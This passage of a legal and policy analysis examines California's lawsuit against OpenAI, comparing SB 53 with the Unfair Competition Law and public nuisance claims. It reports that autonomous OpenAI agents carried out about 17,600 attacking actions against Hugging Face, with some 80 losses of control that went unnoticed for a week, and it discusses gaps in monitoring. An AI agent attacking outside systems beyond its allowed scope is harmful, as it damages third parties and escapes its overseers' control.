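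OpenAI's formal answer to the lawsuit was not yet due in early December. California normally gives a defendant 30 days from service to respond, so the answer would not have been due before 16 December. Bonta wrote in a public newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). There is no known ruling on the state's claims.

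### Where the lawsuit meets the February dispute

One accusation in the state's introduction closely resembles the Midas Project's. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards. The introduction does not mention SB 53, the Preparedness Framework or GPT-5.3-Codex. But Headwaters Wire reports that the state also alleges a failure to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that the Preparedness Framework called for. If that summary is accurate, California has accused OpenAI of failing to follow the same policy, though in later events. No press account of the suit describes a claim about GPT-5.3-Codex.

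The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under that law, so its lawyers could rely on SB 53 without citing it in the caption. The press coverage does not establish whether they do.

They would have difficulty combining SB 53 with the Preparedness Framework, because by July OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under that law. The other two branches of the Unfair Competition Law do not depend on which document was binding, because a company can act unfairly or mislead people by breaking a voluntary promise.

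A court might still have to interpret the Preparedness Framework to decide what monitoring OpenAI had promised, but it could do so without resolving the February dispute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more clearly autonomous than GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI's reading of the rule would help the company less. OpenAI could argue instead that a research test was not large-scale internal deployment.

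Either side could also use OpenAI's admission in February that its internal monitoring was not adequate for a Safeguards Report. OpenAI could cite it to show that it had been open about the limits of its monitoring, while the state could argue that OpenAI knew about a weakness five months before the attack, which would support Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable. There is no public report that either has done so.

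### Why the state might choose older laws

There is no known public explanation for why Bonta named these laws in the caption and not SB 53. The laws he named differ from SB 53 in what the state must prove and what a court can order.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state must show** | A covered developer broke a specific duty, such as following its own framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares |
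| **Money** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and disgorgement of gains | Possibly the cost of removing the hazard |
| **Orders to change conduct** | None mentioned in the penalty provision | Injunction | Abatement, an order to end the nuisance |

The strongest attraction is probably the possibility of an injunction. Bonta wants OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's small fines would do little to achieve that. A court could order specific monitoring and punish OpenAI for ignoring the order.

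The state could also avoid some hard questions of proof by using the older laws. Under SB 53, it might have to prove how much computing went into an experimental model and which framework was binding, and OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception for its statements. Under the "fraudulent" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally needs to show only that a practice was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive.

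SB 53's incident-reporting rule may not have fitted the attack well either. Developers generally have 15 days to report a loss of control that leads to injuries or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack.

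How penalties under the Unfair Competition Law compare with those under SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations. With two defendants, each violation of the Unfair Competition Law could cost up to $5,000, so 200 violations would match one maximum fine under SB 53. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000. The state also alleges that agents took about 17,600 attacking actions against Hugging Face. If a court counted each of those, the maximum would be $88 million. Courts have considerable discretion over how to count violations and might use neither number.

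The older laws have drawbacks too. "Unfair" is a vague standard, and OpenAI can argue that research practices common across the industry do not become a public nuisance because one company's experiment went wrong. SB 53 would let the state make a more precise accusation if a company had clearly failed to do something it had promised in its framework. The missing risk tiers would fit that kind of accusation better than the Hugging Face attack or the February complaint.

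### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen the law

OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 before Bonta's investigation became public. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, its global affairs team wrote that the law should require developers to monitor new models during development, including training and evaluation, for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

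The proposal addresses a real weakness in a law based on reporting, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until about a week after the attack ended. OpenAI made the proposal ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and it is unclear whether any legislator took it up.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, suspected that the changes would also protect OpenAI from competition. New staff, monitoring technology and review committees cost money and slow development, so they could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar argument in a 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

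The worry is limited while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, since Kimura's argument is partly about what would happen if the requirements reached smaller firms. Large rivals would be affected sooner. OpenAI had already begun paying for extensive monitoring, so a legal requirement would make them pay for it too. Kimura said the rules could both favour OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

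The proposal might not have settled the February dispute. A duty to monitor models during training and evaluation might have covered early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the disputed safeguards also concern OpenAI staff's daily use of the finished model, which the new duty would cover only if legislators wrote it broadly enough.
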